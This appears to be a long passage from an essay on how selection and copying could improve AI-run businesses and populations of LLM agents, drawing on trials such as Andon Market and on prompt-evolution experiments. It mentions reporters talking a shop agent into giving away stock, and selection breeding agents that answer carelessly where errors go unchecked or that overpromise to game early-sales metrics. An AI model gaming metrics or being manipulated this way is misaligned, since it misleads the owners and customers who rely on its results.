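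Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London, because employees there felt left out rather than because the first shop had proved itself. Copying also reproduced the shop's weaknesses. The team appointed a second agent as chief executive, but it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

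Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to open its shop, Andon Market, in April 2026. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking the shop, but the founders signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs, but did not schedule anyone for opening day. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

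After five months, the shop had $60,000 of its budget left. Rent for that period comes to $37,500, so the shop's trading loss depends heavily on whether the budget has to cover rent. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One clerk felt he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

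The Stockholm café opened in the same month. Its agent, Mona, advertised jobs within days and hired two baristas. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Willison's blog (2026). The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to name a pastry after itself. If the total includes these deals, they made up nearly a third of it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned. The first two weeks' sales would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the café was worth copying.

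Andon Labs doesn't plan to copy its shops. Its founders told the Observer that they want to find out what agents can and can't do. Co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), though people still do the physical work. In September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets others hand a business to its agents.

Online businesses are cheaper to start. Ben Broca runs the platform Polsia alone, without employees. It offers customers an AI "co-founder" (Garfinkle, *The one-person unicorn*, 2026) for $50 a month plus 20% of revenue (Mixergy, *This AI generates $689K*). An AI chief executive reviews each business every night, and the platform had over 1,000 businesses about a month after its launch (TeamDay, *Polsia*). Polsia later reported more than 5,900 (henrythe9th, *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*). By July 2026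 it had 10,000 paying customers (Exame, *Unipessoas milionárias*, 2026).

Andon Market's budget fell by $40,000 in five months, enough to pay the basic fee for 160 Polsia businesses over the same period. But that fee may understate the cost of running them. According to CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, Broca admitted that he lost money on many accounts for a long time because the AI was expensive to run, until he switched to free Chinese models.

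Few of these businesses appear to earn much. The Next New Thing, a newsletter, called their revenue from their own customers "tiny". Most of Polsia's income came from founders who paid it to run their businesses. These founders own the businesses and make some of the key decisions. Broca told The Next New Thing that about half of Polsia's new customers cancel in the first month, though he said many sign up only to look around.

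If half of all Polsia businesses closed every month and new ones replaced them, a generation would last only two months. Even then, there would be no selection between whole firms, because each new business starts from a founder's idea and not from a successful predecessor. Polsia does select among advertisements within each business, dropping weak ones and spending more on successful ones.

The two human founders of Padelswap, an online marketplace for padel equipment, have delegated less. AI agents run the business within rules the founders set, according to Puls Biznesu's *Ludzie stworzyli zestaw zasad i ramy zarządzania. Cały biznes prowadzą agenci AI* (2026).

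| Trial | Duration | Money | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month in 2025 | Lost money | Staff restocked the shop and acted as wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months in 2025 | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared | Staff approved purchases, delivered goods and handled disputes |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | Budget fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months | Founders signed the lease; two employees did the physical work |
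| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | Over $4,000 in revenue in 14 days, then few sales | Two baristas |
| Polsia's businesses | During 2026 | Little revenue from their own customers | Founders fund them and make some key decisions |

### Fast founding with few survivors

Cryptocurrency tokens show what can happen when founding costs almost nothing. Pump.fun, a website that opened in January 2024, lets anyone create a token in about a minute. Users have created millions, but only about one in a hundred attracts enough money to move to an ordinary exchange. Most of the others attract little interest after the first hours or days.

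Keeping one unit in a hundred supplies up to 6.6 bits of information per round, twice as much as keeping the best tenth. Imitators can launch lookalikes of a popular token within hours, so the cycle is very short. But they copy its name and theme, and much of its success comes from luck and attention that the copies don't inherit. The test also rewards whatever attracts buyers on the first day, including promotion by insiders who then sell. AI-run ventures could face similar pressure if their owners test them for only a few days.

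Organizations can form and close almost as quickly. In November 2021 a group called ConstitutionDAO collected more than $40 million online in about a week to bid for an early copy of the US Constitution. It was a decentralized autonomous organization, which holds money in an account controlled by software and lets members vote on how to use it. Its only task was to win the auction, so it learned in one evening that it had failed, and within days it decided to shut down and offer refunds.

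### Copying inside a single firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he wrote with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel imagines a technology company whose chief executive, managers and workers are all AIs. The company could copy a team that has worked well and assign the copies to a thousand of its own projects. It would no longer have to find and train talented people, so the main limit would be computing power.

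He also expects copies to merge. Specialized versions of the chief executive would work in different parts of the firm, and a central version would absorb what they learned. Improvements would then spread through the company without anyone closing a team. But merging would make the teams more alike, which would weaken selection among them.

Patel writes that nobody can start 100 copies of Elon Musk, give each $100 million and send them into different industries. Someone could do this with AIs. The copies would cost little, but the seed money would total $10 billion.

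If a company can create whatever team it needs, it has less reason to buy from other firms. Patel doubts that the first fully automated firm would inevitably take over the whole economy, because a very large company may lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses correct this slowly. Managers might run an evolutionary process inside the company, giving successful departments more money and computing power.

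The agent teams Patel describes could complete a cycle in days or hours, while profits and losses would test the firm as a whole over months or years. A department could therefore go through many rounds of selection on an internal score before market results showed that the score was misleading.

Patel, who gave the picture only a 25% chance, was describing AIs that can do almost any human job, not the AIs of 2026. One reader of the essay objected that a company that replaces its workers also removes some of the income its customers spend. The scenario *Looking back from 2041*, which is not meant as a forecast, is more cautious about timing. In it, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are "mostly gimmicks" with human boards. Later, the largest companies are best placed to start new firms because they have the most data on which practices work.

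### A legal form for AI-run companies

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, which would give AI agents a lasting legal identity. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would recognize only actions that carry it. The manager could let other agents use the certificate for limited purposes.

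The paper proposes A-corps to solve the problem in its story about the FBI. If an A-corp did harm, people could use its certificate to find its owners. Courts could also punish the A-corp itself, since paying damages would leave it less money to pursue its goals.

They also rely on selection. AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals, so managers would share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Managers who misjudge an agent's goals would lose resources to it, and their A-corps would run out of money and "die". The surviving A-corps would each act like a single agent with consistent goals.

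How long this would take depends on how often badly run A-corps fail. Under the New Guinea formula, well-run A-corps that never fail would grow from 10% of the population to 90% in three and a half years if a tenth of the others failed each month, or in 42 years if a tenth failed each year. At either rate, selection would favour consistent goals, whether or not they were good. The proposal relies on damages and other penalties to make harmful conduct unprofitable.

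A-corps could speed up founding if a government issued certificates automatically, though an owner would still have to prove who they are. They would do little to shorten the search for customers or the test.

### Room for ten doublings

Units can multiply without any closures while there is room to grow, but just ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, taking it from 1,000 to over a million. If every unit produces one copy per cycle, the middle estimates for those ten doublings are 90 days for agent teams, 2.3 years for ventures and 6.7 years for separate companies. A microbiologist would count this growth as ten generations, while the method used for the franchise chain gives ln(1,000), or 6.9.

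Even if no teams are closed, differences in growth rate can considerably change the makeup of a population. Suppose there are 1,000 agent teams, and one belongs to a type that doubles every 9 days while the others double every 18. When the population reaches a million, after about 167 days, the faster type makes up 38% of it.

Resources then run short. If each unit's computing uses a kilowatt of electricity around the clock, a million units need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Another ten doublings would take a thousand gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates. Money could run out sooner. A million businesses would cost $600 million a year at Polsia's basic fee, but $96 billion if each used up $8,000 a month, as Andon Market did. Customers are also limited, and a million new companies is about as many as start with employees in the United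 States in two years.

Once the number of agent teams stops growing, a new one can start only when another closes. If the owners of a million teams close the worst tenth every nine days, a generation takes ten cycles, or 90 days.

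## How long does it take to tell a good firm from a lucky one?

An owner who closes the worst tenth of a million agent teams every nine days has to know which teams are worst. Copying a team takes minutes, but a team's results depend on luck as well as quality, and luck averages out only with time. The test lengths in the earlier table of cycle times were guesses. The right length depends on how large the differences in quality between teams are compared with the swings in results that luck produces.

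### Four years for a venture, 78 days for a shop

Suppose a venture's yearly profit averages $50,000 more than a benchmark, such as what the owner's other ventures earn, and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $50,000. After T years the average lead is still about $50,000, but the typical effect of luck on that average has shrunk to $50,000 ÷ √T, so the lead is √T times as large as the effect of luck. After four years the lead reaches two standard deviations ("two sigma"), a common standard of evidence that a venture with no real lead would exceed only about 2% of the time.

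If a firm's expected lead is d standard deviations per year, it takes (2 ÷ d)² years to tell whether the firm is good or lucky. That is 16 years for a lead of half a standard deviation and 162 days for a lead of three. Checking the accounts every month doesn't shorten the wait, because one month's expected lead is a twelfth of a year's, while the swings shrink only by a factor of √12. With a lead of one standard deviation per year, the owner still needs 48 months.

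Four years is also optimistic. Luck can hide a real advantage as easily as it can create a false one, so after four years the better firm's measured lead still falls short of two sigma half the time. It takes about eight years to have an 80% chance of reaching two sigma.

Shops with many customers can learn faster. Suppose an online shop sells to 2.0% of its visitors and a new version sells to 2.2%. A rule of thumb for such comparisons is:

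visitors per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors buy, and the shop wants to test whether a new version of its site raises that to 2.2%. It needs 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.002², or about 78,000 visitors per version, which takes 78 days at 1,000 visitors a day each. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. If the new version sold to 4% of visitors, about 1,100 visitors per version would be enough, and the test would take just over a day.

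The number of sales matters more than the number of visitors. The 78,000 visitors make about 1,570 purchases, so a café with ten purchases a day would need 157 days to detect a similar 10% difference. In 16 days, an agent team that handles 5,000 refund requests a day could detect a difference as large as the shop's in how often two versions make a mistake.

Learning what is worth copying can take months or years when units differ only slightly and results are noisy. It takes days when a unit does the same task thousands of times, or when one version is far better.

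### Why it pays to stop testing early

Owners don't need to be certain about any single unit for selection to work. If they copy the best tenth after a short test, they will copy many lucky units, but the chosen group will still be better than average. A short test also lets them start the next round sooner.

The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in measured results that comes from real, lasting differences between units:

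reliability = T ÷ (T + k)

T is the length of the test, and k is the test length at which luck and real differences between ventures contribute equally to the differences in their measured profits. If true average profit varies as much between ventures as one venture's profit varies from year to year, k is one year.

With exact copying, the breeder's equation from earlier becomes:

gain per round = reliability × measured lead of the chosen units

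Short tests exaggerate the lead of the top units, because those units got there partly by luck. The gain in true quality is i × √reliability, in standard deviations of true quality among the units. Here i depends only on how strictly the owner selects, and is about 1.75 when the owner keeps the best tenth.

For the separate companies in the middle estimate, for example, everything except the test takes 63 days. If k is 365 days, the reliability after a 50-day test is 12%. The chosen tenth of firms appear to be 5.1 standard deviations better than average, but their real advantage is only 0.61 standard deviations.

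| Test length | Reliability | Real gain per round | Rounds per year | Real gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.09 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 days | 3% | 0.29 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 days | 12% | 0.61 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 180 days | 33% | 1.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 50% | 1.24 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 80% | 1.57 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Very short tests give many rounds that each achieve little, and very long ones give a few effective rounds. If c is the time that the rest of the cycle takes, the best test length is:

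T = (√(k² + 8kc) − k) ÷ 4

This gives a best test length of 50 days for the example, and any length between 30 and 90 days comes within 6% of the best result. The best test is shorter than the rest of the cycle, however noisy the results are. If an agent team's other steps take two days, its test should therefore last about two days, not the week assumed earlier.

The calculation ignores the cost of founding and closing companies. Including it would favour longer tests, because an owner of 1,000 companies who followed the 50-day plan would replace 900 of them every 113 days. The calculation also assumes that the owner restores variety among the companies after each round, and that early results reflect the same qualities as later ones.

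### How well markets sort human firms

Markets test human firms too, although nobody chooses how long the test lasts. Economists measure the outcome by splitting an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from individual firms improving and the part that comes from better firms gaining market share from worse ones, called reallocation. These parts correspond to the transmission and selection terms of Price's equation.

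Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. Each worker produces $100,000 a year at one firm and $80,000 at the other. If both firms improve by $2,000 per worker and the better firm's share of workers rises to 55%, the industry average rises from $90,000 to $93,000. Improvement within firms accounts for $2,000 of the rise, and the shift of workers to the better firm accounts for $1,000.

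Reallocation usually contributes much less than that. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries in the early 2000s. In the median industry, reallocation accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, meaning workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Industries varied widely. In textiles, reallocation accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries.

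Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity explained only 14% to 19% of the variance in firms' sales growth. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity, and firms that were consistently more productive than their rivals grew hardly any faster as a result. Even the 14% to 19% may be too high, since a surge in orders raises both sales and output per worker, even if the firm hasn't improved.

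The data did not reliably show which firms had closed, so they could miss selection through failure. A later study, *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017), followed a representative sample of US firms founded in 2004 for their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in survival. Profitability had a negligible effect on growth and no significant effect on survival.

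In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) found that the most productive tenth of listed manufacturers in each industry kept improving after 2010, while manufacturing productivity as a whole stagnated. But these firms accounted for little of their industry's employment and revenue, and they often fell out of the top tenth. They would be larger if customers and workers moved quickly to the best firms, though some may have looked productive only because of a lucky year or two.

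Markets have sorted firms more strongly in the past. Equitable Growth's *Declining business dynamism and illusive allocative efficiency* reports that four economists traced most of the fall in US productivity growth after 2000 to weaker reallocation between existing firms. Employment in European firms has also become less responsive to changes in productivity, according to *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025). In Japan, by contrast, *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (Fukao, Kim and Kwon) found that reallocation has become more important since the 2010s, though many highly productive firms disappeared through mergers.

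### How random is firm growth?

*Predicting Business Growth* (Nana-Cheraa, Papazoglou and Roper, 2026), which reviews 19 studies, reports that simple regressions often explain less than 9% of the variation in firms' growth. *The future of business growth prediction*, from the Innovation and Research Caucus, describes a case in which the share rose from 3% to 34% on the same data when the model gave each firm its own baseline. This suggests that firms differ in lasting ways that the usual measures miss. But separate baselines improve the fit to past data even when the differences are luck, and a model that relies on them cannot predict how a new firm will do.

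Some of the apparent randomness in firm growth comes from the methods used to study it, as Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014) argued in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*. *Is firm growth random* (2019) compared two methods on 168,055 Belgian and Dutch firms. Ordinary regression explained 5% to 6% of the variation in growth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, explained 16% to 23%, still leaving more than three quarters unexplained. Some machine-learning models have higher scores that are hard to interpret. Nana-Cheraa and her coauthors cite one with 86% accuracy, but if only 14% of firms grew quickly, a model that always predicted slow growth would be just as accurate.

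The growth of new firms looks especially random. *Growth paths and survival chances* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2013) tracked 6,247 British start-ups that began trading in the same quarter of 2004. Over six years, every possible pattern of growth was about equally common, as if each firm tossed a coin every year. The paper compares the firms to gamblers, who win and lose by chance but last longer if they start with more money. Starting size and past growth both affected which start-ups survived.

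Waiting may not make growth easier to predict. *New Venture Survival and Growth* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2012) found that regressions explained less of the variation in start-ups' growth as the ventures got older. If survival depends mostly on the money a venture starts with, owners who copy survivors will partly be selecting for that money, which the copies don't inherit.

Even a long record of success can be due to luck. Ivey Business Journal's *Where Have You Gone Joe DiMaggio* ranked US listed companies by return on assets in each year from 1966 to 2006. It then simulated each company 1,000 times, moving it at random between tenths of the ranking with the same probabilities as real companies. Among companies with ten years of data, more than half of those with four years in the top tenth had probably just been lucky. Only a company that spent all ten years there could safely be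 considered more than lucky. Eleven studies of business success had presented 228 companies as models, but only 30 of them clearly did better than chance would produce in the simulation.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, found more lasting top performers than chance would produce. Some firms really are better, but enough are lucky to fool many observers. Wiggins and Ruefli (2002), in *Sustained competitive advantage*, studied 6,772 firms and found that superior performance is rare and very rarely lasts.

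The simulation's table of probabilities also gives a rough measure of reliability. On a scale from 0 to 9, companies in the top tenth score 9 and average 7.4 a year later, so they keep about 64% of their lead over the midpoint of 4.5. This is higher than the 50% assumed above for a one-year test, but some of the lead comes from things a copy wouldn't inherit, such as brands and patents. Using 64% instead of 50% shortens the best test length in the example only from 50 days to 44.

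### Testing many copies at once

Owners of AI-run firms can average the results of many identical copies. If each copy's luck is independent, 48 copies provide as much evidence in a month as one venture does in four years.

This also changes how many types an owner should try. Suppose an owner can run 1,000 companies for 50 days and wants to find the best type, with the same amount of luck as before. Testing 1,000 types once each yields a winner about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. Testing 20 types with 50 copies each yields 1.7, and 100 types with ten copies each yields 1.9. Testing each type only once does worst because the owner mostly picks the luckiest type.

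However, copies often share their luck. A recession or a fault in the underlying model affects them all, and copies that sell to the same customers take sales from each other. If a fifth of the variance in profit is common to all copies, 48 copies provide only as much information as about 4.6 independent ones, and the test takes about ten months instead of one. Comparing different types in the same market cancels out shocks that affect them equally, but not luck specific to one type, such as a brief fashion for its product. Lenski's team made this kind of comparison by growing two kinds of bacteria in one flask.

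### Simulated customers

Owners could also test a firm on simulated customers, which could produce 78,000 visits in minutes instead of 78 days. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI chief executive that considers buying a competitor, simulates the next three years of the market and then compares 1,000 other strategies in five minutes of computing.

A good simulation can greatly reduce the number of real attempts a program needs to learn a task. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes PILCO, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while methods without such a model can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO requires so much computation that it can't handle problems much more complex than the pole, and a market is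 far more complex.

More simulated visits reduce the effect of luck but not the errors in the simulation. Suppose real customers buy from version A 2.2% of the time and from version B 2.0%, but simulated customers respond too strongly to B's long descriptions and buy from it 2.4% of the time. More simulated visits will then make the owner more confident in the wrong version. If owners copy B and repeat the process, the firms will adapt to the simulation's errors. Simulation is safer for screening out poor designs before a real test.

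### Early indicators

Owners can also select on something that appears sooner than profit, such as first-week sales. In the 50-day example, selecting on a one-day indicator would improve firms faster than the profit test if the indicator's correlation with their true quality were above about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.3, firms would improve by 3.0 standard deviations per year instead of 2.0.

The correlation may not last, because selection also favours anything else that raises the indicator. Suppose first-week sales depend equally on a venture's quality and how much it overpromises. Each point of sales from quality adds a point of profit, while each point from overpromising later costs half a point. If the chosen ventures lead by 10 points of sales, 5 come from quality and 5 from overpromising, so profit rises by 2.5 points. After several rounds the ventures may all be similar in quality,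 while the agents keep finding new ways to overpromise. If overpromising then accounts for 80% of the remaining variance in sales, a 10-point lead consists of 2 points from quality and 8 from overpromising. First-week sales keep rising, but profit now falls by 2 points per round.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Branwen notes that companies use several indicators at once to limit the problem. An agent then has to game all of them, but it can still neglect whatever none of them measures.

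### Profit as a slow check

Branwen's answer is to combine two levels of selection. Inside a firm, managers and software learn quickly from measures that may be wrong, such as the number of daily users. Profit and bankruptcy give slow feedback from outside, which nobody in the firm can redefine and which Branwen calls unbiased. This feedback eventually removes firms misled by their internal measures, though it doesn't help a firm decide what to do today.

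He illustrates the idea with an experiment in which DeepMind trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned from points for actions such as capturing flags. The points gave them plenty of feedback, but an agent could score many points and still lose. After each set of matches, the training program therefore compared agents only by whether they won, and replaced those that did badly with altered copies of better ones. Some of the alterations changed how many points each action earned, so selecting for wins gradually made the points a better guide to winning.

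Companies get this correction much more slowly. Branwen observes that a large one such as Sears may take decades to die. Suppose a company's agent teams complete a cycle every nine days, and each year it loses an amount equal to one standard deviation of its yearly profit. That loss takes four years to reach two sigma, and by then the teams can have gone through about 160 rounds of selection on a misleading score. A loss three times as large would reach two sigma after 18 rounds. Investors who cover a firm's losses can delay the correction further. Profit is also an unbiased measure only of what the owner earns.

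An owner with many firms can at least check an indicator of quality much faster than an owner with one. If an indicator's correlation with true quality is 0.3, its correlation with profit measured over a 50-day test is only about 0.1, because most of the differences in profit are luck. About 720 firms are enough to detect that correlation, so an owner with 1,000 could learn within 50 days whether the indicator still tracks profit, while an owner with 20 could not.

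## How many rounds have populations of AI agents needed to change?

Researchers who experiment on AI agents can avoid most of the wait for profits, because a computer can mark an arithmetic answer at once, fine the agent that got it wrong and replace that agent before the next question. Several groups have selected among agents this way, and others have let agents redesign themselves or their teams. Their experiments provide measured numbers of rounds to compare with the formulas.

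### Twenty agents and 25 questions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes small markets in which 20 agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They had no calculator, and the researchers turned off the model's extended thinking mode.

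Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, nobody checked the answers, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five survivors with the highest average profit per round, had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent with 1,000 units.

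The agents didn't know the payment rules, got no feedback and kept no memory, so none of them could improve on its own or plan how to survive. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. Any steady change had to come from which prompts survived, or from a consistent bias in how the model rewrote them.

The researchers ran each market ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last when errors brought fines. When tokens cost money, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

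The second market put no price on accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model gets these problems right mostly by writing out the steps, and an agent that writes less skips steps. Biologists call two characteristics correlated traits when selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and number of tokens was 0.82. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In the other market, the surviving prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

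### The same experiment without selection

Claude might tend to make prompts longer and more careful when it rewrites them, which would raise accuracy even if bankruptcy were unrelated to an agent's quality. To measure this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This makes the selection term in Price's equation zero on average, leaving only the transmission term.

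Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%, and answers grew from 310 tokens to 383. Chance would produce a rise in accuracy that large about 4% of the time, but the standard correction for the 12 tests the researchers ran raises that figure to 12%, above the usual 5% threshold. With only ten runs, a test can easily miss a real effect, and the researchers say they can't rule out a bias.

If the bias is real, it might explain about a fifth of the rise from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. The neutral populations gained 29 points, about half the 57 gained in that market, but they also replaced more than twice as many agents. Each neutral run had about 48 newcomers, so each newcomer added roughly 0.6 points. At that rate, the 19 or so newcomers in a run of the market with fines would add about 11 points.

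In the market that charged for tokens, the same bias would have pushed accuracy up while selection pushed it down. The evidence for selection is also stronger there. Final accuracy was 10%, compared with 67% in the neutral condition. After the correction, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 times, compared with about once in 25 for the gap between 94% and 67%.

### Less than one generation

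On average, 0.74 agents went bankrupt per round in the market that fined errors, and 1.99 in the market that charged for tokens. The number of generations in each market is therefore:

- fines for errors: 0.74 × 25 ÷ 20 = 0.9 generations
- charges for tokens: 1.99 × 25 ÷ 20 = 2.5 generations

Counting agents gives nearly the same result. In ten runs of the first market, 386 agents answered at least one question. Of these, 200 were founders, which leaves 18.6 newcomers per run, or 0.93 of a generation. In the second market, 685 agents took part, or 2.4 generations. The small difference probably comes from newcomers that replaced agents after the last question and so never answered one.

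These numbers are far smaller than the hundreds of generations that a gene with a 3% advantage needs to spread. One reason is that the agents' success varied widely. An agent that was always right gained 100 units a round, while one that was always wrong lost 400 and went bankrupt after three questions. An agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average founder was right 37% of the time, lost 215 units a round and could expect to last about five rounds. In the other market, the average founder lost 209 units a round.

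Good agents were probably also present from the start. In the extreme case where every founder was either always right or always wrong, an accuracy of 37% means that about seven of the 20 were always right, and the market only had to replace the other 13. It replaced almost 19, so several of the copies could have turned out badly.

The remaining reason is that Claude wrote the variants. Each was a complete, sensible prompt, and a single rewrite could add a whole way of working, such as checking every calculation. Random changes to a prompt's letters would mostly do nothing or produce nonsense.

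Rewriting the prompts also kept the population varied. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder. Exact copying would have made them identical, leaving selection no differences to act on, but each descendant had a different prompt, so selection could continue. It had not finished by the last round, when the average agent still lost 60 units per question.

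Twenty-five rounds is neither a minimum nor a typical figure. The researchers chose the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction after a pilot, so they partly tuned the experiment to show an effect within that time.

### What the market leaves out

Each unit in this experiment was one agent with one prompt, and the agents didn't talk, trade or set prices. Every newcomer got free starting money and had a paying customer from its first round, whereas finding customers is one of the slowest steps for a separate company.

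An arithmetic answer is also unusually easy to judge. Even so, a newcomer could become a parent after one lucky answer, because getting its first question right gave it an average profit of 100 units a round, the highest possible where errors brought fines. One month's profit in a real market is a much weaker measure of quality, so copying firms that quickly would spread many more bad ones.

In the market that charged for tokens, customers paid for any answer. This is less artificial than it may seem, because AI-run firms do pay for tokens, and many customers can't check the advice, summaries or code they buy. A more realistic market would both charge for tokens and punish errors, but the two rules can't be combined at their present rates. In the market that fined errors, agents ended up right 94% of the time and wrote 443 tokens on average. An agent with those averages would lose more than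 370 units a round under both rules. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing mixed incentives, other models and other tasks.

### Copying winners and repairing losers

In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an earlier experiment of this kind, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe. Agents played a game in which they could give resources to each other. In each of ten rounds, the better-performing half survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after hearing advice from the survivors. By the measure used here, ten such rounds amount to about five generations. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of this came from selection and how much from each model's habits in writing strategies.

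In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents divide up a task by auction. At each step the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task. Agents therefore earn money by leaving the work in a state that the next agent will bid highly to continue. They also pay rent, so idle agents go bankrupt as well as bad ones.

The system creates new agents either by copying the richest agent with small changes to its prompt or by amending a failed agent's prompt to fix what went wrong. Each new agent bids slightly more than its strongest rival, so it wins the first auction it enters and is tested immediately.

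After only 30 training tasks about company filings, the population's score on 20 test questions rose from 45% to 60%, or from nine correct answers to twelve. The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the system removed. The full system averaged 52.5% over several runs, compared with 33.5% when it no longer copied rich agents and 26.0% when it no longer repaired failed ones. Removing either part lowered the score by four or five correct answers, so both seem to matter, but 20 questions are too few to show which matters more.

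The best results look weaker beside the averages. On mathematics problems, a population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but averaged 43.9%. A single agent on the same model scored 51.9% without the tight limits on answer length that Qi and colleagues imposed on the population.

Over 40 rounds of a run on scientific questions, descendants of a single agent made nine of the eleven successful attempts. Over five rewrites, this line's prompt grew from four instructions to eight. It is easy to see why the additions would help. They included comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and putting the answer back into the original equations.

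Other studies report much larger numbers, but these are little help in estimating how many rounds a population needs to change. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 2,000 generations in which users copy the AI assistants of more successful users, but 2,000 is just the length of the run. The assistants' strategies came from a fixed set, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mix without settling on one type.

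### Redesigning whole teams

A team of agents resembles a firm more closely than a single prompt does. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) had teams write kernels, the small programs that make graphics chips run AI models quickly. An AI supervisor watched one team at a time, worked out why its progress had stalled and designed the next team, including its roles, how its members worked together and what records they kept. Each new team inherited all the earlier files.

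In the longest run, the first agent kept abandoning a difficult method for an easier one that could never be as fast. The supervisor added a second agent, which blocked any code that avoided the difficult method. The new team produced the first correct program to use that method, but it ran at only 6.5% of the speed of an expert-written program, down from 15%. An owner who copied the fastest version in each round would have discarded it. The supervisor kept it, and later teams built their fastest programs on the same method.

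Teams did not always use the files they inherited. The fourth team recommended a way around a problem that was holding up the work, but the next three teams ignored it because the advice was in the fourth team's report and not in the shared notes. The supervisor then created a role for combining all the findings and made later teams read the result. The next team got the method working in a test.

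This run went through more than 100 team designs and ended with a program 1.21 times as fast as the expert-written one, averaged over 47 workloads. On another task, the speed rose over 21 versions from 2.2 to 4.06 times that of the standard program. Cao and colleagues also tested a fixed team of four roles on the first task. It reached 0.31 times the expert speed, compared with 0.74 for the evolving teams, though they report 0.55 for the fixed team elsewhere. Both figures support redesigning teams, but the fixed team was run only once.

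The teams in this system don't compete with each other, so it has no population and no generations. A firm that reorganized itself this way 100 times would have none of the turnover counted in earlier estimates.

*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) describes a system with a little more selection. Agents revise their own prompts after each task, write notes about their teammates and propose new roles and rules for the team. The system keeps each change to the team unless it clearly worsens results on tasks set aside for testing. If that check rejected one change in ten, it would add at most 0.15 bits of information to the team's design per round, and the rest would come from the agents that proposed the changes.

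| Experiment | What changes | Rounds | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines for errors | Prompt of one agent | 25 | 0.9 | Accuracy from 37% to 94% |
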